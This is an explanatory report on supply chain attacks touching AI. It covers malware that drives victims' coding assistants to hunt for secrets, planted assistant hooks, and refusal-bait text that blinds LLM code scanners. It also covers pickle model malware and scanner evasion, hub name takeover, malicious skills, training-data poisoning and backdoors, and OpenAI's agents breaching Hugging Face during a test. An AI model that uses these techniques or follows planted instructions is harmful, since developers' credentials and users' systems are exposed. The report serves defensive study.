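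On the day of the attack, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker had needed to compromise "multiple independent security controls". That description is hard to accept given its later analysis, which showed that one token was enough to reach the repositories, override the branch rules, rewrite the release workflow and steal the other engineers' tokens.

The office device would have been a more independent check, because an attacker can copy a token over the internet and use it from anywhere but cannot copy a laptop that way. Some circumstantial evidence suggests that the device rule was holding the attacker back. The attacker had an owner's token from October 10 but published nothing until the week LiteLLM relaxed the rule. But the attacker may also have spent those eleven days preparing the malware.

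If LiteLLM enforced the device rule through a GitHub setting that an owner could edit, the attacker could have removed the rule with the same token used to override branch protection. The rule protects much better if no single account can change it.

### Under two hours on PyPI

The malicious package was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, and the malicious Docker images were available for up to 2 hours and 34 minutes. LiteLLM's unchangeable version tags didn't protect users who relied on rolling tags, which move to each new release. During the attack, the tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all pointed to the malicious image, so a server that fetched "main-stable" could have received it automatically.

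The security company Wiz estimates that users downloaded the package about 49,000 times, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). The estimate comes from ClickPy, a public tool that tracks PyPI downloads, so it excludes the Docker images. As in March, the number of victims is probably much smaller than the number of downloads. But within about four and a half hours, the attacker was already testing stolen cloud credentials to see which AI models they could run.

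According to Socket, users normally download LiteLLM about 23 million times a week, or nearly 2,300 times a minute. At that rate, they would have downloaded all versions about 237,000 times while the malicious one was available. The 49,000 downloads are about a fifth of that, compared with 46 per cent in the same calculation for March. Perhaps more users had started to pin their versions or delay installing new ones. However, the comparison is rough because the two download counts come from different sources.

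Outsiders also seem to have noticed the October attack sooner. The Upwind researcher reported it 27 minutes after the upload, whereas in March PyPI received its first report after about 79 minutes. Quarantine then took about as long in both cases, another 77 minutes in October and about 73 in March, although the Upwind report may not have gone straight to PyPI.

### What would have stopped the attack

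Revoking the master key in May would have stopped this attack without delaying any releases. LiteLLM had already found the leak and decided what to do, but nobody confirmed that the old key had stopped working. A team can add that check to its procedure for handling leaks. Trivy's developers had similarly missed some of their secrets before the March attack.

A GitHub token with fewer permissions would probably have stopped the attack too. If the Agent Platform's token had only allowed proposing changes to certain repositories, the attacker could have submitted malicious code but would have needed an engineer to accept it. Limiting permissions this way doesn't delay releases, though somebody has to work out which permissions the agents need. It matters more as companies give more agents access to their code.

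An automatic check of the source repository's name would have blocked the attacker's release, and would add only seconds to each release. The check has to run somewhere the attacker cannot edit, because an attacker who can alter the release workflow could also remove a check inside it. The attacker could have passed the check by putting the malware into LiteLLM's real repository, but outsiders could then have seen the malicious code there.

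Changes to the release workflow should have at least as much protection as the releases. A project could require a second person to approve any such change with a physical device, and let no account, not even an owner's, waive the rule on its own. Most projects change their release workflow much less often than they publish, so this would rarely delay anything. However, repairs would take longer if the pipeline broke while the second person was away.

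Requiring approval from a device in the office is the safeguard that noticeably slows releases. LiteLLM publishes a stable version every Tuesday morning, and one planned approval a week takes little time. But daily bug fixes need daily approvals, and an urgent fix at night or on a weekend has to wait until someone gets to the office. The requirement also hinders intruders. The October attack began at about 4 a.m. Pacific time, when an approval from the office would have been unlikely.

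A project can reduce the work of approving releases by maintaining fewer versions. From late June, LiteLLM actively supported its four most recent stable lines, so a single fix could require several releases. *Release cadence changes and an LTS version pilot* (2026) announced a one-month trial, starting in November, of a version with long-term support. If customers accept one less frequently updated line in place of several, LiteLLM will have fewer releases to approve.

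After its analysis, LiteLLM published a post on October 30 explaining what had failed and what it was changing. It had already begun revoking every token connected with its internal systems and suppliers, which addresses the October attack much more directly than keyless signing does. It also brought in the security company Trail of Bits and announced on November 23 that more fixes were coming.

Slower approval is hardest to justify for serious security flaws. LiteLLM argues that AI agents let attackers exploit a published fix almost immediately. Since November 12 it has offered a private registry where it releases fixes for the most severe flaws before making them public. LiteLLM can then take more time over the public release without alerting attackers, but users without access to the registry wait longer for the fix.

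## Malware that spreads between developers and uses their AI assistants

In the LiteLLM attacks, people chose which package to infect. A package worm is malware that automates that choice. It steals publishing credentials from a developer's machine, uses them to infect the developer's own packages, and spreads to the machines of people who install those packages.

### How a package worm spreads

The cycle begins when a developer or a release pipeline installs an infected package. The malware runs during installation, or when a program first loads the package, and searches the machine for publishing credentials. It checks the registry for the packages those credentials control, then publishes a new version of each with a copy of itself inside. Anyone who installs one of these versions can start the cycle again.

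A worm grows if each infected package leads, on average, to more than one other. A simplified estimate of that number is

R = m × s × p

where m is the number of machines that install one infected package before the registry removes it, s is the share of those machines that hold a working publishing credential, and p is the number of uninfected packages each credential can publish. If 1,000 machines install the package, 1 in 500 holds a working credential, and each credential opens five new packages, R is 10. The registry would have to remove infected packages more than ten times faster to bring R below 1, at which point the worm would die out. Real outbreaks are much less even than this, because most developers publish nothing and a few control hundreds of packages.

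An attacker can also use the copied credentials to attack again long after the registry has removed the packages. In October, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI* that a hacker had used a developer's GitHub account to replace the files of a tool from the French cloud company OVHcloud. Researchers traced the compromise of that account to March.

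### Nx and its second wave

Nx, a tool for building and testing software, has about six million installations a week. In August 2025, attackers put malware into it that used the victims' own AI assistants and stole credentials, including npm tokens. The stolen credentials led to further attacks, but as far as the published accounts show, the malware did not use them to spread by itself, as a worm would.

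The break-in began with an automated check on the titles of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. The check ran with the permissions of the Nx repository even when a stranger proposed the change, and an attacker could write a title that the system executed as a command. According to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, a security researcher publicly pointed out the flaw about six hours after the Nx team introduced it on August 21. The team tried to remove the flaw the next day, but the faulty version remained accessible, and the attacker used it on August 24.

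*S1ngularity*, written by Strumpflohner for the Nx team, explains that other weak settings made the flaw much more serious. The check's GitHub token could alter the repository because Nx still had an old default setting, which GitHub had tightened in 2023 for new repositories only. The attacker could also use that token to start the publishing workflow, which held the npm token. The attacker copied the npm token and used it to publish malicious versions from outside the pipeline. These versions therefore lacked provenance attestations, which helped the Nx team recognise that they were not its own, but npm still let users install them.

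Strumpflohner says the malicious versions were available for four hours, but Kurmi's *s1ngularity* (2025), a report for the security company StepSecurity, gives a figure of just over five.

The malware used ordinary code to collect environment variables and GitHub and npm tokens from each machine. It also checked for the command-line versions of three AI assistants (Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q), which can read files and run commands on the user's computer. It launched any it found with a prompt to list files that might contain secrets or cryptocurrency wallets. Then it uploaded the results to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. This meant the attacker didn't need a server to receive them, but anyone who found the repository could read them.

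Wiz, a cloud security company, reported in *s1ngularity's Aftermath* that more than 1,700 users had secrets exposed in this way. In a second wave, someone used the leaked GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted at least 480 compromised accounts and over 6,700 exposed repositories, many of which contained further passwords and keys. It told The Hacker News (2025) that it could not confirm whether the same attacker was behind both waves, since the first had left the tokens where others could take them. From August 31, a third wave exposed more than 500 repositories from a single organisation.

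Slow revocation made the later waves possible. Almost 90 per cent of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub had removed the repositories that exposed them, and almost 80 per cent still worked on the evening of August 29. GitHub then revoked tokens in bulk, which left roughly 5 per cent valid. Many victims' employers didn't know about the leaks, which were often in employees' personal accounts, outside the company's logs. Most of the about 50 large organisations that Wiz contacted had heard nothing about the leaks before.

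### From Shai-Hulud to Mini Shai-Hulud

The Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm packages in September 2025. The attackers behind a related campaign in 2026 called it Mini Shai-Hulud. The security company Socket dates that campaign from April 29, 2026, according to heise's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*. Snyk dates it from September 2025, probably counting the original worm. Several security companies attribute the 2026 campaign to TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack on LiteLLM.

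On May 11 the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries for building websites. It took them six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

TanStack's release pipeline published to npm with short-lived credentials instead of a permanent token, a method called trusted publishing. GitHub pipelines can cache files so that later runs don't have to rebuild them, and at TanStack a job that handled outsiders' proposed changes could write to a cache that the release pipeline also used. The attackers put altered files in that cache. When the release pipeline loaded them, the malicious code took a publishing credential from the pipeline's memory and used it at once. Trusted publishing limits how long a stolen credential works, but an automated attack needs only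 a few minutes.

An outside researcher noticed the malicious versions within 20 minutes, according to Linsley's *Postmortem*, TanStack's own account. But they remained downloadable for hours. TanStack couldn't remove them itself because npm doesn't let publishers withdraw a package that other packages depend on, as devtake explains in a summary of that account. The rule is meant to stop publishers from suddenly breaking other people's software.

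The largest wave came on May 19 through one npm account, "atool", which maintained 547 packages, many of them in @antv, a family of charting libraries. Snyk describes two bursts between 01:39 and 02:06 UTC, each with more than 300 malicious versions. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits @antv Ecosystem, 639 Compromised npm Package Versions* (2026) counts 639 compromised versions. Corgea reports that Socket found these in 323 packages, while another company, SafeDep, counted 637 versions of 317 packages.

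Socket had by then recorded 1,055 malicious versions of 502 packages across the whole campaign, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits Hundreds of npm Packages in AntV Ecosystem*, so about 60 per cent of the versions came from the one account. The two bursts also look more like a script working through a list than a chain of infections from one developer to the next. A campaign's package count may therefore reflect how many packages the stolen accounts could publish more than how well the worm spreads by itself.

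### OpenAI and Mistral

OpenAI used the infected TanStack packages. Its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published on May 13, reports that the malware reached two employees' devices and, through them, a limited number of internal code repositories. The attackers took some credentials from those repositories. OpenAI found no evidence that they obtained user data, reached its production systems or altered its software. These are the company's own findings from the first two days, although it had hired an outside forensics firm to help.

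The affected repositories also contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. A thief could use one to try to pass off a fake app as OpenAI's. The company found no sign of that but replaced the certificates and required Mac users to update their apps by June 12. It didn't revoke the old Mac certificate immediately because that could have stopped people from installing genuine apps signed with it. Instead, it blocked Apple's notarisation (an automated security check) for new apps using the old certificate, so Macs would reject a fake unless the user deliberately overrode the warning.

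OpenAI had started introducing a waiting period for new packages after an earlier incident involving Axios, another JavaScript library. It says the waiting period would have prevented the download, but the two devices didn't have it yet.

Mistral, a French AI company, ended up distributing the malware. The company traced the incident to one developer's device and reported no effect on its infrastructure (Mistral, 2026). The attackers published malicious copies of the packages that other people's programs use to reach Mistral's models. The npm copies failed because they referred to a missing file, but version 2.4.6 of the Python package, mistralai, worked. When a program on a Linux machine loaded it, the package started a hidden process that collected credentials. According to Mistral's timings, both the npm and Python copies were online for about three hours.

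Mistral normally releases the Python package through trusted publishing. But GitLab's security advisory database entry *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) records that version 2.4.6 had no matching source code or release run and that the upload bypassed the normal pipeline, so another way of uploading evidently still worked. A project that adopts trusted publishing also has to delete its old publishing tokens, or a worm can keep using them.

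OSV's *MAL-2026-3608* (2026), a record in a public database of malicious packages, describes mistralai 2.4.6 as part of the worm, able to steal credentials and use them to spread to every package they gave access to. LiteLLM, a widely used product, was not affected because it sends requests to Mistral's models directly over the web and never installs the mistralai package.

### Assistants as tools and as targets

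In the Nx attack, malware already running on the machine used the AI assistant to search files. The search depended on the model interpreting the request correctly, accepting it and carrying it out. Kurmi calls Nx the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools to find and steal data. An attacker had tried something similar a month earlier with Amazon's Q Developer extension, according to Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*. That attacker added instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources, but Amazon said the instructions did not run successfully on customers' systems.

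Some malware targets coding assistants by changing the files that control them. These assistants read settings and instructions from the project folder, and some settings contain commands, called hooks, that run automatically at the start of each session. Developers use hooks for chores such as checking that they have the right software installed. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* describes how the @antv malware added a hook that ran its credential stealer whenever the developer opened the project in Claude Code. The model can't refuse to run the hook because Claude Code runs it directly, without going through the model.

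Hive Security points out that uninstalling the infected package doesn't remove such a hook. The altered file can also travel with the project to other developers' machines. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) describes Hades, a worm that appeared in June 2026 and spreads this way without infecting any package. It uses a stolen GitHub token to add settings for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and VS Code (a code editor) to every repository the victim can change. A colleague who then downloads and opens one of those projects may run the malware. Fogel, whose company sells protection for AI systems, says Hades reached 73 Microsoft repositories.

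Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on both roles in September 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the group found that TeamPCP's credential stealer, DUSTMAKER, hides files in the assistants' own project folders, where they look like ordinary clutter. Mitchell's *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (2026) reports that some of these files get assistants to run the attackers' scripts, and that other credential thieves now search assistants' configuration files for API keys, which developers sometimes leave there in plain text.

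Google found that the group also exploited AI models' safety training. In the Nx attack, refusals had protected some victims. Some samples of this group's malware, however, contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons, probably to make an AI security scanner refuse to read the file and so miss the malicious code beneath them. A company that scans code with a language model should therefore treat a refusal as a warning and send the file for another check.

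### Whether the AI element made the attacks worse

The Nx data suggest that the AI search added little to an ordinary theft. Wiz examined the leaked material from more than a thousand victims. About half of all victims had at least one of the three assistants installed, but many searches failed:

- Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. One version of the request claimed to be part of an authorised security test, and this wording led to refusals.
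- Gemini's default restriction to the project folder stopped almost a quarter of its searches.
- In many other cases the assistant searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

The assistants produced stolen data in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 different working secrets in the 20,000 files from these searches, while the whole attack leaked more than 2,000. The AI searches thus found perhaps one in twenty of the leaked secrets, and conventional code found the rest.

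Wiz argues that the attackers would have done better without the victims' AI assistants. They could have asked a model to write the search program beforehand, tested it and shipped the finished code, which would have behaved the same way on every machine. Calling an AI service from the victim's computer also leaves a record with the provider. Wiz suspects that the attackers used AI mainly for its novelty.

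This argument is strong for August 2025 but weaker for later attacks. The Nx attacker tried three versions of the request within hours, using assistants less capable than today's. A more capable assistant might find a password in an unusual place that a fixed list of file names would miss. Its search may also be harder for security software to recognise, because the commands differ each time and come from a program the user trusts. However, newer models may refuse more often, and the attacker still needs an assistant that is installed, logged in and free to search the whole disk.

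The changes to configuration files are a better reason to think that assistants have made these attacks worse. Malware has long been able to restart itself through a computer's start-up files, but those stay on one machine, while a project's settings go to everyone who works on it. VS Code can also run tasks when someone opens a folder, so this problem is not unique to AI. But assistants have made such files more common and given attackers more places to hide commands. Assistants also read plain-language instructions, which conventional scanners are poor at judging.

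Assistants may also have helped the worms indirectly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, Google's report suggests that assistants have sped up programming so much that developers probably examine new packages less carefully. That is plausible but hard to measure. TeamPCP also collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals, which makes infections more profitable but doesn't require any AI.

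On balance, the malware's use of AI assistants has so far complicated cleanup more than it has worsened the theft. The worst losses at Nx came from ordinary tokens that stayed valid for days, and the @antv wave was large because one account had hundreds of packages.

### Permission prompts, isolation and secrets

Coding assistants normally prompt the user for approval before they take a risky action. The Nx malware started them in modes that skip these prompts, so the prompts protected only developers whose assistant refused to enter such a mode. Wiz found that Claude sometimes refused because the user had not yet approved the mode. Companies can block these modes on any machine that holds valuable credentials. Prompts offer less protection against hooks, because Fogel reports that some run without asking as soon as a developer opens the project.

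It therefore helps to check the files before opening a project. In *Beyond source code*, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026) recommend that organisations define which assistant files a repository may contain and, ideally, require an automated review of those files before they are added. They describe a malicious task file, apparently part of a fake coding test for job applicants, that no antivirus program detected for several days. Both work for Google and promote its AI scanner as a solution, but a colleague can also read the files without any new software. After an infection, developers should inspect these files before reopening the project, or a hidden hook may steal the replacement credentials too.

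Isolation limits what an assistant can reach if somebody hijacks it. Gemini's restriction to the project folder shows that even a simple default can help. A developer can go further and run the assistant in a container, a closed-off environment that holds the project but none of the developer's personal files or keys. The packages have to run in the container too, because malware in a package installed outside it can read everything the developer can, without using the assistant. Isolation is also less convenient, since an assistant that cannot reach a database or a cloud account cannot help with work that involves them.

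Keeping secrets off the machine protects them from both AI-assisted and ordinary searches. Strumpflohner advises developers to keep tokens and API keys in a credential manager rather than in plain-text configuration files. This protection is incomplete. Hive Security lists the command-line versions of password managers among the worm's reported targets, and malware may be able to read a manager the user has unlocked. Credentials that expire quickly and give access to only one project limit the damage further.

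Nx replaced its npm token with trusted publishing, rather than just storing the token more securely, and now requires a person to approve each release with a second login factor. If that factor is on a separate device, a worm can't copy it, just as the October attacker couldn't copy LiteLLM's office laptop. The approval requirement interrupts the worm's spread before it can publish the next infected package. For a maintainer with hundreds of packages, this may be more useful than any setting in an AI assistant.

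## Model files, model hubs and agent add-ons that carry code

Developers often get models the same way they get packages, by naming one in their code and letting a program download it. Many come from Hugging Face, a model hub, or website where people publish models and datasets. Each model has its own repository, which may contain settings, scripts and documentation as well as the weights. An attacker can hide malware in any file that the user's computer will run, and in some formats that includes the weights file.

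### Why loading a model can run a program

To save a model, a program has to turn the objects in its memory into a file. Python's standard tool for this, pickle, can save almost any kind of object because it writes instructions for rebuilding the object. A program that loads the file carries out those instructions. They can call Python functions, including ones that start other programs or connect to the internet, and this code runs with the permissions of whoever loaded the model. Malicious code in the file can therefore steal that person's passwords during loading, before the model has produced any output.

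PyTorch's usual model format is essentially a compressed pickle file, according to ReversingLabs, a security company. Hugging Face warns of the danger of pickle files in its documentation, but developers still use them widely because they are convenient. Hugging Face told ReversingLabs that it could ban pickle files, do nothing, or allow them and try to make them safer. It chose to allow and scan them.

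Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the model's numbers and a short description of how they are arranged, with no instructions that could run when a program loads the file. Hive Security recommends extra scrutiny of any model that has no safetensors version. For older files, PyTorch has a weights-only mode that restricts what a pickle file can do during loading, though Hive Security still prefers safetensors.

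The safer format, safetensors, protects only the weights file. Some models also need their own Python scripts, which the user's computer runs as ordinary code. Safetensors doesn't change how a model behaves either, so it preserves any backdoor trained into the weights.

An attacker can get a malicious model to users by uploading it under a new name, taking over a trusted account or registering a name that its owner has abandoned. Different checks help in each case:

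| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the user sees | A check that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New name | A free account | A publisher's name that is slightly wrong | Following the link from the real developer's website |
| Account takeover | An access token that can change the model | The correct name with a new version | Pinning an earlier version by its commit hash |
| Reused name | A name that nobody currently holds | The correct name, perhaps after a period of errors | Pinning by commit hash or keeping a private copy |

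### A fake copy of an OpenAI model

On May 7, 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model on Hugging Face (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The attackers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run an accompanying script. The script displayed fake training output while it secretly downloaded a program that stole passwords from Windows computers. On Macs and Linux machines, the download failed without a visible error.

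The stolen data included cryptocurrency wallets, screenshots and session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in to a website. A thief with a valid session cookie may be able to skip the second login check. HiddenLayer therefore advises victims to wipe the computer before using it to log in to anything, and to treat their browser sessions as stolen even if they never saved a password. The malware was in the script, so using only safetensors weights would not have protected a user.

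The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the model, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, such as a first and last name followed by three digits, which strongly suggests that most of the likes were fake. HiddenLayer gives no similar breakdown of the downloads, so the download count is of little use for estimating the number of victims.

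HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical script in six repositories that another account had uploaded on April 24, about two weeks earlier. Several had names based on well-known models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Hugging Face removed the fake OpenAI repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

### Stolen tokens and the conversion bot

Checking the publisher's name doesn't help when an attacker has taken over the real publisher's account. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023), a study for the company Lasso Security, provides an early measure of this risk. Lasso searched Hugging Face and GitHub for access tokens that people had accidentally made public, and found 1,681 that still worked. These tokens gave access to accounts at 723 organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft.

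According to SecurityWeek, 655 of these tokens had write permission, which a thief would need to replace a model, and 77 of those could change organisations' repositories. These 77, less than 5 per cent of all the exposed tokens, posed the greatest danger to other users because organisations publish many of the most popular models. The study measured exposure in late 2023, so it doesn't indicate how many tokens are exposed now. It also doesn't show that anyone used the tokens to tamper with a model.

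Automated accounts on a hub can be even more valuable to an attacker. Hugging Face had a service that converted pickle models to safetensors, a safer format, and offered the results to the models' owners. To convert a pickle file, such a service normally has to load it, which can run any code inside it. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes a malicious PyTorch model that let researchers impersonate the conversion bot. They could then have proposed changes to any model whose owner trusted the bot, and replaced users' models.

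### Abandoned account names

Programs usually request a model from Hugging Face by the publisher's name and the model's name. If a publisher deletes its account, the publisher's name becomes available again. An attacker can register it, upload a model under the old model's name and wait for programs to download it. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), research for the security group Unit 42, showed that this worked on major cloud services.

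When a publisher deletes its account, programs that request its models start to fail, which gives developers some warning. If the publisher transfers its models to another account before deleting its own, for example after a merger, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, and the programs keep working. But if an attacker then registers the old name and recreates the model there, requests go to the attacker's copy. The software may never have failed, so its developers have no obvious reason to check.

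Saraf and Balassiano searched the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry for models whose publishers no longer existed on Hugging Face. For each service, they registered one of those publishers' names and uploaded a model containing code that would connect back to their computers. When they deployed the model through the catalogue, they gained access to the environment running it. On Google's service, this was a container with limited reach. On Microsoft's, they gained the environment's permissions, a starting point for an attack on the rest of the customer's account. They removed the malicious code after each test.

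They also found thousands of open-source projects, some of them popular, that referred to models under names anyone could register. That count includes every project open to the attack, whether or not anyone had exploited it. Customers may also choose a model from Google's or Microsoft's catalogue without realising that the files come from Hugging Face.

Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now checks its catalogue every day and blocks models whose publishers have disappeared. If an attacker registers a missing publisher's name before the next check, a check that only looks for missing publishers would not detect the takeover. The daily check also doesn't protect people who download directly from Hugging Face.

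Pinning a model by commit hash protects those users better. The attacker can recreate the name but not a version with the same hash, so the download should fail rather than deliver the attacker's file. For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning the model and then keeping a private copy, so the system no longer depends on the hub. The copy won't receive the publisher's later corrections unless somebody updates it.

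### What hub scanners catch and miss

Hugging Face checks pickle files with Picklescan, which looks for functions listed as dangerous. In early 2025 ReversingLabs found two malicious models on the hub that Picklescan had not flagged. Both contained code that would give an attacker remote control of the computer. They didn't imitate any popular model, and ReversingLabs thinks they were probably tests of a new method. CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in a catalogue of software supply chain attacks, dates the discovery to February 2025, but ReversingLabs says it reported the models to Hugging Face on January 20.

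The attackers had compressed both models in an unusual format, which probably explains why the scanner missed them. PyTorch's normal loading function couldn't open them, so a victim would have had to unpack them another way. The pickle data inside was also broken just after the malicious code in the file. ReversingLabs tested whether this damage alone could hide an attack. It made a harmless pickle file that created a text file when loaded, then broke a copy of it by adding one byte near the end.

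Picklescan correctly warned about the intact file. It reported an error on the broken one but didn't identify the dangerous function. When the researchers loaded the broken file, Python also reported an error, but only after creating the text file. The scanner checked that the whole file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, but Python runs each instruction as it reads it. An attacker could therefore put the malicious code before the broken part of the file.

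Hugging Face removed the two models within 24 hours of the report and changed the scanner to detect threats in broken files. But a scanner that looks for known dangerous functions will still miss any that aren't on its list, and researchers at another security company, Checkmarx, had already found several unlisted ones. A list of permitted functions would be safer, because the scanner would flag anything unfamiliar, but it would also flag more legitimate models. ReversingLabs notes that some harmless pickle files contain code too.

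These tests show how Picklescan failed, but two missed models and one altered byte are too few cases to estimate how often it fails. ReversingLabs also sells its own scanner. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that in most cases Hugging Face flags a suspicious model but leaves it online, and users download it at their own risk. Even a correct warning may therefore not protect anyone, and an automated pipeline may never show it to a person.

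The fake OpenAI model shows another limit of scanning. Its script fetched commands from a public website, where the attackers could change them without altering the repository. A scanner that examined the repository would have found the script but not the password stealer. To catch such an attack, a scanner would have to flag any download of outside commands as suspicious.

### Whether the Hugging Face break-in altered any models

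In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities, as SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* explains. The break-in raised doubts about the files users had downloaded, because an intruder inside a hub might be able to alter models without stealing their publishers' accounts.

The agents got in through a malicious dataset. Like models, datasets can come with code, such as a script that loads the data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the dataset exploited both a loading script and a flaw in the handling of its configuration file, which let the agents run code on a machine that processed datasets. They then collected credentials and reached several of the company's internal systems.

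Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruders had altered public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that it hosts for users). It also says it checked its own software packages and container images and found them clean, which is a stronger finding than an absence of evidence. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported both findings as an absence of evidence. SANS Internet Storm Center wrote that no public models, datasets or Spaces had been tampered with, which goes further than the company's statement.

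Hugging Face later reported finding no unauthorised changes to code in its software supply chain and no changes to its databases from the machines it had examined, according to the blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The post notes that these findings don't prove that the intruders lacked permission to make changes. On the available evidence, tampering with public models seems unlikely, but users have to rely mainly on Hugging Face's own investigation. Users who recorded a model's hashes before July can check its files against them. Hugging Face also advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, which would prevent anyone from using a stolen token to change their models later.

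### Signed models and inventories

Model signing would make such a check easier. The publisher signs a list of hashes of every file in the model, and the user's software checks the files against that list before loading them. If the publisher keeps the signing key away from the hub, an attacker can't produce a valid signature for a replacement model by breaking into the hub, registering an abandoned name or stealing only a hub token.

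A signature is less useful against a new malicious model, because its creator can sign it with their own key. As with signed packages, users have to know whose signature to expect, and a publisher may unknowingly sign a model that contains a backdoor.

An AI inventory, often called an AI bill of materials, lists the models, datasets and packages in a product, with their versions and sources. It lets a company quickly check whether it uses a model that has turned out to be malicious, though it doesn't block an attack. Compiling one means searching more than the code that normally loads models, because Saraf and Balassiano also found references to reusable model names in default settings, documentation and example notebooks. An inventory should also record where a cloud catalogue obtained each model, or the customer may overlook a dependence on Hugging Face.

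Their findings also give some indirect evidence of how common such checks are. Thousands of projects and the catalogues of two of the largest cloud companies still referred to models whose publishers had disappeared. Regularly checking an up-to-date inventory against the hub would have revealed many of these references. This suggests that careful tracking of models was far from universal in 2025, although it doesn't measure how widely inventories or signatures were used.

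### Connectors and skills for AI agents

AI agents get many of their abilities from add-ons. A connector lets an agent use an outside tool, such as an email account or a database. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to other software, and are called MCP servers. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts to run, that an agent reads when it needs to do a particular kind of task.

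A connector is an ordinary program, so it can be attacked in the same ways as a software package. It also needs permission to use the tool it connects to. A malicious email connector could send each message correctly while secretly copying it to the connector's author, and the agent's answers would look normal. Storing the model as safetensors wouldn't prevent this, because the connector isn't part of the model. A company can reduce the damage by giving each connector its own credential, limited to the mailbox or database it needs.

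Skills can change how an agent works even when they contain no program. Google Threat Intelligence Group found attackers experimenting with a skill for Claude Code built from more than 85,000 past software flaws, which a Chinese reporting platform had collected between 2010 and 2016. The material was meant to help the model look for flaws as an experienced specialist would. This skill helped the attackers who used it, but a malicious skill could influence an agent in the same way, making it ignore certain flaws or send files to an outsider.

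That makes skills hard to scan. A tool that searches for dangerous functions may find a malicious script, but an instruction to upload a folder can be harmless in one skill and theft in another. Someone has to compare the instructions with what the skill is supposed to do. Developers can pin a skill to a version they have read, just as they would a package, and run the agent where it can't reach unrelated files. But if a skill fetches further instructions from the internet, those can still change after the skill is pinned.

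## How training data is poisoned and how much it takes

A model whose file contains no malicious code can still misbehave because of data poisoning, an attacker's changes to the data it learned from.

### What counts as data poisoning

Some attackers want to make a model worse, perhaps to harm the company that sells it. Others want it to repeat a false claim or favour a product. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested this by training models on text that favoured one company over its rival, in pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. An attacker can also plant a backdoor, which is especially hard to notice because ordinary tests are unlikely to include its trigger.

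Training data is also full of accidental errors, such as wrong captions and outdated facts. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues explain in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that large models cope well with random errors, but that a tiny amount of deliberate poison can cause a mistake the attacker has chosen. Random errors tend to cancel out because they differ from one another, whereas an attacker can make every poisoned example push the model toward the same mistake. A developer who finds a false statement in a dataset may still be unable to tell whether somebody planted it.

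Sabotaging training code is a different attack from poisoning data. In October 2024, for example, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, announced that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. The company later sued him, reportedly accusing him of manipulating code.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses "data poisoning" for attacks that change only the training data, and "model poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker changes the training procedure and gives the victim the resulting model. If the intern changed only code, he did not poison any data. His case doesn't fit model poisoning well either, because ByteDance was training the model itself and he seems to have wanted the work to fail rather than to plant a particular behaviour. With the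 same access he could perhaps have altered the training examples instead, which would have been data poisoning. The difference matters to a defender because restricting who can change the training code helps against a hostile insider but does nothing about a poisoned web page that the code correctly downloads.

### Expired domains and well-timed edits

Before 2023, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. Carlini and colleagues found two practical ways for an outsider to do this.

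The first, which they call split-view poisoning, is to buy domains that a dataset lists. Many large image datasets contain only web addresses and a caption for each, because storing and distributing the pictures would be expensive and raise privacy and copyright problems. Developers download the pictures themselves, sometimes years after the publisher made the list. By then some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys one can replace its pictures but not the captions in the list.

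Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or some 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. To test whether such a small share could do harm, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy, choosing ones hosted on domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen image in 60 per cent of attempts. In a second test, the poisoned data made a safety filter classify a chosen harmless image as sexual content more than 90 per cent of the time.

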